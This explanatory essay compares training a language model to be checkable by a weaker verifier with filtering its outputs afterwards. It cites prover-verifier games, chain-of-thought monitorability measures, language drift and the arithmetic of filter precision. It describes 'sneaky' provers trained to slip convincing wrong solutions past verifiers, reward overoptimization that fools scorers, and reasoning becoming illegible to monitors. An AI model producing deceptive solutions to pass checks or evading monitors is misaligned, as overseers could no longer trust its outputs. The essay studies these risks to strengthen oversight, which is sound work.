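# Training a model to be checkable versus filtering its outputs afterwards

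## The prover, the verifier and the two points at which a check can act

Language models sometimes give answers that the people relying on them can't easily check. One proposed remedy is to have a second, weaker model (or a person) judge whether each answer is correct. Researchers call the strong model the prover and the weaker one the verifier. The verifier can act at two points. In checkability training, its verdicts are used to update the prover during training, so that the prover learns to write reasoning the verifier can follow. Filtering happens after generation and leaves the prover unchanged; the verifier only rejects or ranks its outputs.

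A school problem shows what the verifier is up against. Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times Aliya's age, and Shawna's father is five times Shawna's. How old is the father? Here are three solutions:

- Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times as old, so 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so 5 × 9 = 45.
- 60 − 15, also 27 + 18, half of 90 the same, so 5(3 + 3 + 3) or 15 · 3, hence 45.
- The father is five times as old as Shawna. Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15, and the father is 5 × 15 = 75.

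OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives longer versions of the first and last examples, both from a model in training. The middle example is invented, based on a description in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) of a model rewarded only for right answers. That model came to solve each question in several ways, and later in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

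Suppose the verifier is good at arithmetic and poor at everything else. It accepts the first solution, since each line is one small multiplication with its reason beside it. The second solution has the right answer, but nothing ties 60 − 15 to anyone's age, so the verifier rejects it or guesses. The verifier accepts the third solution, which is dangerous because that solution contains a mistake. Both multiplications are right, but an earlier step uses a five instead of a three, and the verifier doesn't check the solution against the question, which is the only way to catch the error.

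Two papers make this more plausible. Kirchner and colleagues show wrong solutions that a trained verifier scored highly, and the flaw in one of them is also a mistranslation of words into equations. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that their verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics, because even a small verifier worked well on a much larger model's solutions.

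### Correct, checkable, accepted

The prover is the model that produces an answer together with reasoning meant to support it. The verifier estimates whether that answer is correct, usually as a score. Legibility is how reliably a weaker reader can tell from the reasoning whether the answer is correct. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful record of how the prover reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues separate legibility from explainability because an explanation of the model's inner workings can be accurate without helping anyone decide whether the answer is right.

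"Correct" also needs a definition. In the maths experiments, each problem comes with a known answer, and a program labels a solution "correct" if its final answer matches. This ground-truth label is crude. A solution that swaps the two multipliers, making Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 3 × 15 = 45, is labelled "correct" because 45 is the right final answer, even though it gets Shawna's age wrong. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that flawed solutions of this kind got into their training data labelled "correct". They also describe a case in which their verifier gave a low score to faulty reasoning that ended on the right number, which counts as an error under the label even though the verifier was right by any ordinary standard.

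Two further terms make up the formal counterpart of legibility, which is called checkability. Write $x$ for a problem, $\pi(x)$ for the prover's solution, $c = 1$ for a correct solution and $v = 1$ for one the verifier accepts (0 otherwise, in both cases). Kirchner and colleagues then require:

- Completeness: for every $x$, $c(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$. The prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts.
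- Soundness: for every $x$ and every prover $\pi'$ from the same model family, if $c(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$ then $v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$. No prover of that family, however deceptive, gets a wrong solution past the verifier.

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything if its prover never errs. No pair of neural networks meets both conditions exactly, so the experiments require only that the prover be correct with high probability, and that the verifier accept most of the prover's correct solutions and withstand a limited set of attacks. The experiments are deliberately restricted to one model family because the verifier only has to hold up against the kind of model whose answers people want to use.

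Strictly, checkability is a property of a prover and a verifier together, over a whole range of problems. In a looser sense, a single solution is checkable if it gives the verifier enough to reach the right verdict. A solution can then be correct, checkable or accepted without being either of the other two. The scrambled solution is correct but not checkable, and the verifier may well reject it. If the verifier accepts it on a lucky guess, it has accepted something it could not check. The verifier accepts the answer 75, which is neither correct nor, for this verifier, checkable. OpenAI also gives a wrong solution from an earlier round of training, which gets Shawna's age right but then states that 5 × 9 = 36. This solution is checkable, because a verifier that can multiply will find the error and reject it.

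### Where the idea comes from

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) say that an efficient way of proving theorems should make it possible to prove a true theorem (completeness) and impossible to prove a false one (soundness). Checking a proof should also be quick, however long the proof took to find. The verifier does not have to trust the prover, which has unlimited computing power. The verifier has limited time but can flip coins and ask the prover questions.

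One of their examples shows how such a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's claim. The prover claims that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, meaning that no whole number squared leaves remainder $y$ when divided by $x$. The verifier secretly flips a coin $n$ times. Depending on each flip, it sends the prover either a random square or a random square multiplied by $y$, and asks which kind it is. If the claim is true, the two kinds differ and a powerful prover can always tell them apart. If the claim is false, both kinds are random squares, so the prover can only guess, and it gets every answer right with probability $2^{-n}$. With twenty flips, that is about one in a million. László Babai independently devised a similar scheme, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the prover sees the verifier's coin flips.

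Such a protocol is mathematically proven to be sound against every possible prover. A neural network used as the verifier has no such proof, and most of the difficulties with learned verifiers come from this.

Machine learning researchers first used verifiers to choose among a model's outputs. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to predict whether a solution reaches the known answer, had another model write many solutions to each problem, and returned the solution the verifier scored highest. They cite an earlier storytelling system, from 2020, that sampled several continuations and ranked them with a model trained on human preferences.

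In the same year, Anil, Zhang and colleagues returned to the older idea and used the verifier's verdict in training (*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, 2021). Their game rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for persuading the verifier whether or not the claim is true. They tested it on small algorithmic tasks. Kirchner and colleagues extended it to large language models, using GSM8K, the 8,500 school-maths problems that Cobbe's team had released. Both uses of a verifier have therefore been tested on the same kind of problem, which makes them easier to compare.

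### Changing the weights or leaving them alone

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the prover writes a batch of solutions to a problem, and a rule gives each one a reward. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the prover's weights to make the tokens of higher-reward solutions more probable and those of lower-reward solutions less probable. Thousands of these adjustments change how the prover writes.

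In checkability training, the verifier's score is part of the reward. If the first solution to Shawna's problem scores well and the scrambled one scores badly, the update makes short, explained steps more likely. This effect may extend to many other problems, since the same weights produce those answers too. If the wrong answer, 75, also scores well and no ground-truth label lowers its reward, the update makes that kind of mistake more likely too.

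Filtering leaves the prover unchanged but alters what reaches the user. The prover writes one or more solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system either rejects the low-scoring ones or returns the highest-scoring of n candidates, a method called best-of-n. Choosing the best of several candidates amounts to drawing from a new distribution of outputs, which can drift further from the prover's own as the number of candidates grows.

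KL divergence measures such a drift, whichever method caused it. For an original distribution $p$ and a new one $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

Suppose a prover writes a clear solution half the time, and some intervention raises that to 90%. If we classify solutions only as clear or unclear, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is also used in training. Kirchner and colleagues subtract a small KL penalty from the reward, which discourages the prover from moving far from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper, shows that such a penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that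 enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Some models can then get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of quality tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it. A verifier's score is such a measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) invokes the law for models that learn from an imperfect proxy for human preferences, where raising the proxy's score too far reduces true performance. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes training runs that seem healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while results on outside evaluations peak and then decline. Filtering can cause the same problem, because selecting high-scoring outputs also raises the score. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall once their verifier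 had too many candidates to choose from. They suspected that a wider search finds more solutions that fool the verifier.

### Shape the prover, or select among its outputs?

Given the same verifier, should its verdict shape the prover or only select among the prover's outputs?

Checkability training trains the prover and repeatedly retrains the verifier on the prover's latest deceptions, so the final verifier is usually harder to fool than the original. A fair comparison would let the filter use the final verifier too. Otherwise, training would get credit for an improvement that filtering could also have had.

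The main argument for training is that it gives the prover a tendency to write checkable solutions even when no verifier is present. A filter protects only the outputs that pass through it, so anyone who runs the prover without the filter gets its default output. A filter also can only choose among the solutions the prover writes. If every candidate looks like the scrambled solution, the filter can't produce a clear one. There is some evidence that the benefit of training extends beyond the verifier used in it, since OpenAI reports that training against a weak model also made solutions easier for people to evaluate.

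The case for filtering is that it doesn't change the prover. The prover keeps its full accuracy, whereas provers trained to be checkable have gained less accuracy than those trained only for correctness (the "legibility tax"). More importantly, filtering doesn't train the prover to get its answers accepted. Selection may favour mistakes that look good, but the prover doesn't learn to make them more often. Kirchner and colleagues themselves warn that optimization pressure on a model's reasoning could limit its performance and make it more likely to hide its intent.

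How far we can rely on the first case depends on how widely the disposition applies, and experiments have so far established less than the word "disposition" suggests. The prover in Kirchner and colleagues' study is a single model with two prompts, a helpful one for producing correct solutions and a "sneaky" one for producing convincing wrong ones. The same weights therefore tend towards clear, correct work under one prompt and clear, deceptive work under the other. Kirchner and colleagues trained only on school maths and did not study whether clear reasoning there carries over to anything else.

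## Measuring legibility, and what models trained only for correct answers produce

Before building a filter or training a prover, it makes sense to check whether the verifier can already tell the prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. If it can, a filter may be enough; if not, a filter has little basis for choosing between them, and the case for training is stronger. Researchers have measured legibility by timing people as they judge solutions, by asking a strong model to rate the text, and by giving a weak model part of the reasoning to see whether it can finish the problem. These methods can give very different results for the same prover.

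### Timing people

The most direct test is to show people a mixture of right and wrong solutions and count how often they judge correctly. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and asked them to judge the solution itself, not just its final number. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so guessing would score about 50%. They collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than chance. They also recorded how long people took to reach a correct verdict.

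Without this balance, someone who accepts everything would look skilled whenever the prover is mostly right. The order of the solutions matters too. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors saw solutions in the order of the training rounds over a month, and the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue distorted the results.

This test needs both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, so it leaves out problems that the prover always or never solves (around a third of them in each round). The time limit also penalizes long solutions, even if every line is clear. Finally, the results are about people, and a small language model used as the verifier may have different difficulties.

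### Rating the text

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure that developers could easily run on every new model. It is meant to help people spot misbehaviour in a model's reasoning trace, the working the model writes out before its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, reads each trace and scores it from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, is whether a person can read and follow the text. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer.

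Their rating instructions include a question about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that contains only a statement of the need to compute √25 = 5 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. A full explanation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English.

When the researchers encoded traces or rewrote them in an invented language, legibility scores dropped to half the maximum or less, and when they deleted reasoning steps, coverage scores fell. But for real traces from five reasoning models answering hard questions, nearly all scores were close to the maximum, with average legibility between 97.3% and 99.9% and average coverage between 95.3% and 99.4%. Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between models mostly negligible.

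The main limitation for our purposes is that they rate only traces that end in a correct answer. They have a good reason, since a model writes confused traces when problems are too hard for it, and including those would make the score partly a measure of ability. But it means that the solution making Shawna's father 75 would not be rated, and that is the kind of solution a verifier most needs to catch. The rater is also strong, and the researchers point out that its ability determines which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks. They did not test models that were trying to evade the rater, and they advise against training on the scores because of Goodhart's law.

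### Letting a weak model finish the problem

A weak verifier may need steps that a strong rater can supply for itself. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) therefore measure what a weak model can do with a trace in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They take a trace that led to a correct answer, cut it off after every third sentence, and give each truncated version to the weak model with the question. The weak model continues the trace and answers. They call the result transfer utility.

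The first-order version is an average. At each point in the trace, take the share of traces from which a weak model gets the right answer. Average that share over the weak models, then over all the points:

$$\text{first-order transfer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{W} s_W(x)\right).$$

Here $s_W(x)$ is the share of the prover's traces from which weak model $W$ reaches the right answer after seeing the first $x$ per cent. $M$ is the number of weak models and $N$ the number of points, which are 2% apart. (If several pieces of one trace fall within the same 2%, their average counts.)

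Suppose we cut a trace at only four points: a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through, and at the end. If the weak model fails at the first point and succeeds at the other three, the trace scores 0.75. A trace that doesn't include the crucial step until its last line might score 0.25, even though it reaches the same answer. But a trace that starts with the answer could score 1 without containing any reasoning.

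Roytburg and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They add a second-order score, which is high when the points at which the weak model first succeeds are spread evenly along the traces and low when they bunch together. They also recompute the main score using only the text before the correct answer first appears. The ranking of provers stays much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the original ranking. (These are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.)

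The study covers 12 open models and three datasets: 5,000 competition maths problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from American law school admission tests (LSAT). Each model attempted every problem, producing 84,396 traces. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). To keep the comparison fair, the researchers computed transfer utility only on problems that all the large models had solved.

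GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate prover, at 81%, but came 11th out of 12 in first-order transfer. Across the study, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for trace length. The tendency is weak and has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy, at 70%, and first in transfer, while Magistral-Small had middling accuracy and came last in transfer. When each model is ranked once across all three datasets, the published ranks correlate at only about −0.17. The result is therefore good evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee usable reasoning, but much weaker evidence that greater accuracy makes reasoning less usable.

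GPT-OSS-120B is also one of the five models that Emmons and colleagues rated, where it scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The two studies used mostly different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, they probably differ because a strong reader can follow a compressed argument that a weak one can't. Whether length helps also depends on the reader. Longer traces tend to transfer better (a correlation of 0.68), but a long trace would probably do worse with a contractor who has 45 seconds.

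### Does transfer predict checking?

Transfer utility covers only correct traces, and finishing someone's correct working is a different task from finding the mistake in a wrong solution. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also tested the same weak models, and the somewhat larger OLMo-3-7B, as verifiers. Some of the wrong solutions were the provers' own failures on problems that most of the models got wrong. Others were correct traces in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error and carried it through to the final answer.

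The table gives the share of wrong MATH solutions that Phi-3-Mini caught for six of the provers. Accuracy and transfer rank cover all three datasets.

| Prover | Accuracy | Transfer rank (of 12) | Planted errors caught | Own errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 87.7% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 75.2% | 52.0% |
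| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 77.2% | 34.9% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 70.4% | 53.0% |

When tested with planted errors, GPT-OSS-120B looks much like the other provers, but Phi-3-Mini missed almost two out of three of the errors that GPT-OSS-120B made itself. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, since the provers did not all fail on the same problems, and a model that rarely fails tends to fail on harder ones. But anyone who tests a verifier only on planted errors could become far too confident in it.

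On MATH, solutions from provers with higher transfer utility were generally easier for Phi-3-Mini to check. Transfer utility was most clearly linked to precision, the share of flagged solutions that were wrong, with a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for the provers' own. On LSAT, with planted errors, precision also rose with transfer utility (a correlation of 0.82), but the share of errors caught did not. On GPQA, no relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that checking a science answer requires facts that a small model lacks and can't work out from the trace. Phi-3-Mini was barely better than guessing on GPQA, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on wrong and right solutions) of 54% to 57%.

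The choice of verifier also matters. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance on planted MATH errors, and it caught fewer of them in traces with higher transfer utility. All of these results are correlations across about a dozen provers, and the researchers don't claim that raising transfer utility would make a model easier to check. I would treat the measure as an easy way to spot a suspect prover on tasks where a reader can check each step from the text alone, but not as a substitute for testing the intended verifier on actual mistakes.

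### Rewarding nothing but the right answer

GPT-OSS-120B's developers trained it for many things at once, so we can't tell from its low rank what caused the problem. To find the cause, we need experiments that follow one model through training.

In the best-known study, from 2024, Kirchner and colleagues took a GPT-4-family model that had already learned from human-written maths and trained it further on school problems. Apart from a small KL penalty, the reward came entirely from a binary grader that checked only the final answer. They then showed contractors solutions from the starting model and from steps 3,000 and 7,000 of training.

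The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct answers from its wrong ones. With the trained prover, they were noticeably less accurate and slower, even though the prover was much better at the problems. The decline was greatest on questions the prover could not reliably solve. This is a problem for oversight because those are the questions people most need to check.

The solutions had also grown longer. By about step 8,000 they were hitting the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply. Stopping training earlier would have given a less accurate, more legible prover, but the researchers knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

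This result comes from one model family on one easy dataset, so it shows that the problem can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Two studies from 2026 go further, though both use small models.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus, again rewarding only the final answer. They tracked two properties of the reasoning:

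- Sufficiency is whether the reasoning points to an answer by itself. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and ask another model, gpt-4o-mini, to guess it twice, once with the question and once without. If the guesses agree, the trace counts as sufficient.
- Causal importance is whether the prover uses its own reasoning. They cut the trace short at each point, force the prover to answer, and measure how far the probability of its final answer differs from what it was with the full trace.

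Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in sufficiency (a correlation of 0.57), but only very large accuracy gains were a good sign that sufficiency had risen. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 percentage points.

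Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended up low, this worked about as well as reasoning first. The model didn't need the reasoning on these tasks, so the reward created little pressure to improve it.

Sufficiency is a lenient test. The scrambled solution from earlier, with its 60 − 15 and 27 + 18, would probably pass, because any reader could work out a deleted 45 from the arithmetic, with or without the question. Yet the solution doesn't show that 45 is the father's age. The study also uses a strong model, gpt-4o-mini, as the reader, so it doesn't show how well a weak verifier could follow these traces. But if gpt-4o-mini can't work out the answer from the reasoning, a weaker verifier is unlikely to do better.

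In the same study, the researchers took eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero and first trained the model on 64 explanations written by a stronger model. After the usual reward training, sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the explanations. Adding the sufficiency score to the reward also helped, and final accuracy on these tasks stayed about the same.

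### Language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, are more pessimistic. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which in their analysis means a reward for the correct final answer only.) They define language drift as the KL divergence between what people would write in reply to a prompt $x$ and what the model $\pi$ writes, averaged over prompts:

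$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

Nobody can compute the human distribution $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$, but the definition is enough to prove three results. Training on final answers alone puts no upper limit on drift, because the reward depends only on the chance of a right answer, whatever string of symbols leads to it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate complete worked solutions, does limit drift, because moving too far from the examples makes the imitation worse. Finally, for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward.

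Sullivan and Koller conclude from the last of these theorems that we can't restrain drift without restraining performance. I think this is weaker than it sounds. The highest possible reward requires the model to put all its probability on one answer to each question. People's answers vary, so this counts as infinite drift even if the reasoning remains perfectly clear. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that this still changes what the reasoning means. They say the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a good score requires in practice, and they haven't tested it experimentally.

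They tested whether reward training causes more drift than imitation. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K by both methods, using five random seeds for each combination, for 30 runs in total. Three small models then read growing portions of each trace, without seeing the question, and tried to guess the answer the trained model had given. A trace counted as more legible when these guesses were more accurate.

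Traces from reward training scored lower than those from imitation by 0.24 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma, measured as the area between the two legibility curves. For Qwen they scored 0.02 higher, a negligible difference. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy barely changed any of these figures.

Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to what Qwen could already do. It solved many of the problems before training and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two models had to discover new behaviour. If they are right, drift comes from learning new tasks. This is plausible, but it rests on one exception among three models and doesn't fit well with the 2024 experiment, in which the starting model was already fairly good at school maths and still became unintelligible. These provers were also weak. After reward training, Gemma solved just 12% of the validation problems,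 so most of the answers the readers were trying to guess were wrong.

Llama and Gemma traces from reward training were again harder to follow than those from imitation when the readers were other copies of the same model, trained in the same way from different seeds. Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. A verifier with the same base model and training method as the prover may therefore be no better at reading its reasoning than an unrelated model.

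### What a filter inherits

A filter can only choose among the solutions the prover writes, so the prover's training limits what it can select. If the prover was trained only on final answers, the verifier may be unable to follow some correct solutions and may score some wrong ones at least as highly. Even when a few candidates are clearer than the rest, the verifier may not score them higher. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and with a third model that grades maths step by step. All three scores had at most a negligible relationship with transfer utility.

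It is tempting to check all this by looking at how many solutions the verifier accepts. But that number mixes up the prover's accuracy with the verifier's judgement. Let $a$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and $\beta$ the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. Then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = a\alpha + (1-a)\beta.$$

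Suppose one prover is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its incorrect ones. The acceptance rate is 0.72 + 0.06 = 78%. Another prover is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of its correct solutions and 75% of its incorrect ones. Its acceptance rate is also 0.48 + 0.30 = 78%. But about 8% of the first prover's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with about 38% of the second's. The acceptance rate can also rise without the solutions becoming clearer, either because the prover gets more answers right or because its mistakes become more convincing.

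An evaluation should therefore measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, on problems with known answers, using the prover's own mistakes and the verifier that will do the filtering. If $\alpha$ is high and $\beta$ is low, it makes sense to try a filter before anything more drastic. If $\alpha$ is low, the filter will reject correct work, so each usable answer will take more attempts. A high $\beta$ is worse, because mistakes get through and the user has no sign that anything went wrong.

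## Filtering outputs after generation: procedure, yield and cost

If a verifier accepts most of a prover's correct solutions and few of its wrong ones, a developer can build a filter without changing the prover. The developer chooses a verifier, calibrates it on labelled outputs from that prover, sets an acceptance threshold or uses best-of-n selection, limits the number of retries, and decides what happens when nothing passes. The right choices depend heavily on how often the prover is right before filtering.

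### Choosing and calibrating the verifier

The prover itself, given a different prompt, is the most convenient verifier but usually a poor one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from sudokus to science questions. It scored each pairing of solver and verifier by its verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from a verifier of another family, such as a Llama model checking a Qwen model. The gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

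Measuring verifier gain takes only one verdict per solution. To test whether it predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues let the prover in each of 144 prover-verifier pairings make up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted one. The predictions matched the actual gains much better with ten attempts than with three. Many of the verifiers were at least as large as the provers, so the study is more useful for choosing a verifier family than for determining how weak a verifier can be.

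Calibration means labelling a sample of the prover's outputs as correct or incorrect, running the verifier on them and counting its mistakes. The sample has to come from the prover that the filter will serve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how often the standard tests for a set of short programming problems (HumanEval) pass a wrong program. The rate was 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, and 31% for programs by GPT-4o. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models also accepted wrong maths answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from the 8-billion-parameter version. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each prover so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. A developer can fix this in a scored verifier by resetting its threshold, but pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset.

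Error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the problem. Iyengar forecast how much a majority vote of nine verdicts would improve on a single verdict for graduate-level science questions. With 64 draws per question, the forecast based on error rates pooled over all questions was 10 percentage points, but the actual improvement was 4.8. A forecast using each question's own error rates was 4.6.

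Showing that a verifier rarely accepts wrong outputs takes many labels. Even if it rejects all 300 wrong outputs in a test, it could still accept 1% of wrong outputs overall, because a verifier with that error rate would reject all 300 about one time in twenty.

### Yield, precision and cost

A filter's cost depends on the acceptance rate from the previous section. From here on, $p$ (previously $a$) is the share of outputs that are correct, $r$ (previously $\alpha$) is the verifier's recall on correct outputs, and $f$ (previously $\beta$) is its false-positive rate on incorrect ones. The acceptance rate is then $pr + (1-p)f$, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

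$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

If every draw has the same chance of passing the filter, the average number of draws needed to get an accepted output is one divided by the acceptance rate. The average number needed to get an accepted output that is also correct is $1/(pr)$, where $pr$ is the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

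| Invented case | $p$ | $r$ | $f$ | Precision | Draws per accepted output | Draws per correct accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear solutions | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Scrambled solutions | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 82% | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Hard problems | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% | 7.1 | 22.2 |

With clear solutions, 60 outputs in 100 are correct. The verifier accepts 54 of them and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 58 accepted outputs are correct. The prover with scrambled solutions is right just as often, but the verifier can follow so few of its correct solutions that it accepts only 18. It still accepts 4 wrong ones, so precision falls as well as yield.

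On hard problems the verifier is as good as in the first row, and yet about two thirds of what it accepts is wrong. The ratio of correct to incorrect outputs among those accepted shows why:

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}.$$

The first factor depends on the prover and the second on the verifier. A verifier with $r=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ multiplies the odds by nine, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into 27 to 2 (93% precision), but odds of 1 to 19 into only 9 to 19. To reach 93% precision on the hard problems, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.35%. Confirming that rate by the method above would require testing about 850 wrong outputs with no false acceptances. Verifier gain can be misleading here, since it is 27 points on the hard problems, compared with 22 for the scrambled solutions.

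Drawing more outputs can't make up for a prover that rarely writes solutions that are both correct and legible. Suppose a prover is right 60% of the time, but only one output in a thousand is both correct and clear enough for the verifier to follow. If the verifier accepts 90% of those and none of the other correct outputs, it will accept about one correct output in a thousand draws. With $f=0.1$, it will also accept about 40 wrong ones. Even correct answers can be this scarce, and those that are also legible can only be rarer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 attempts at each of a set of maths problems, and on many of them the model rarely found the right answer.

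### Threshold or best-of-n

Most learned verifiers give a score, and the developer can accept every output that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both $f$ and $r$, so a strict filter suits a system that can generate more outputs. Iyengar shows this with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. A method that chose the threshold from a labelled sample did better by using no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

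These figures count an abstention as a failure, so a team that would much rather have no patch than a bad one might still want to filter a single attempt.

Best-of-n always returns an output, however bad the candidates, unless the developer also sets a minimum score. Whether it beats a threshold depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar compared the two using Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On competition maths, the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among candidates that a language model had accepted. On the graduate science questions, the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single verdict by a language model. A larger n also makes the candidates more likely to include a mistake that the verifier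 scores too highly.

Using a threshold can require fewer candidates than best-of-n, because the system can stop at the first one it accepts, while best-of-n always generates all n. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping early matched the success of a fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

### How many retries

The table treats all problems in a row as equally difficult, but real workloads mix easy and hard problems. In Iyengar's example, a Llama model solves competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

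When problems vary in difficulty, outputs accepted on later draws are also less likely to be correct. Suppose half the problems are like the first row of the table ($p=0.6$) and half like the last ($p=0.05$), with $r=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ throughout. An output that passes on the first draw is correct 81% of the time. This falls to 73% for outputs that first pass on the second draw, 62% on the third and 52% on the fourth, because each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. If the system retries every problem until an output passes, 63% of the answers it returns are correct.

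How low a precision is tolerable depends on what a mistake costs. If a correct answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, an acceptance is worth having only when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

For $c=4$, the precision must exceed 80%, so in the mixed example the system should make one attempt and then stop, even if further attempts would take no compute.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, ran this kind of test on code. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval problem, accepted those that passed the standard tests, and used a larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The models solved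 easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances came from harder problems and were more often wrong. The best limit varied a lot between models. For some model families, errors rose much more slowly with extra attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

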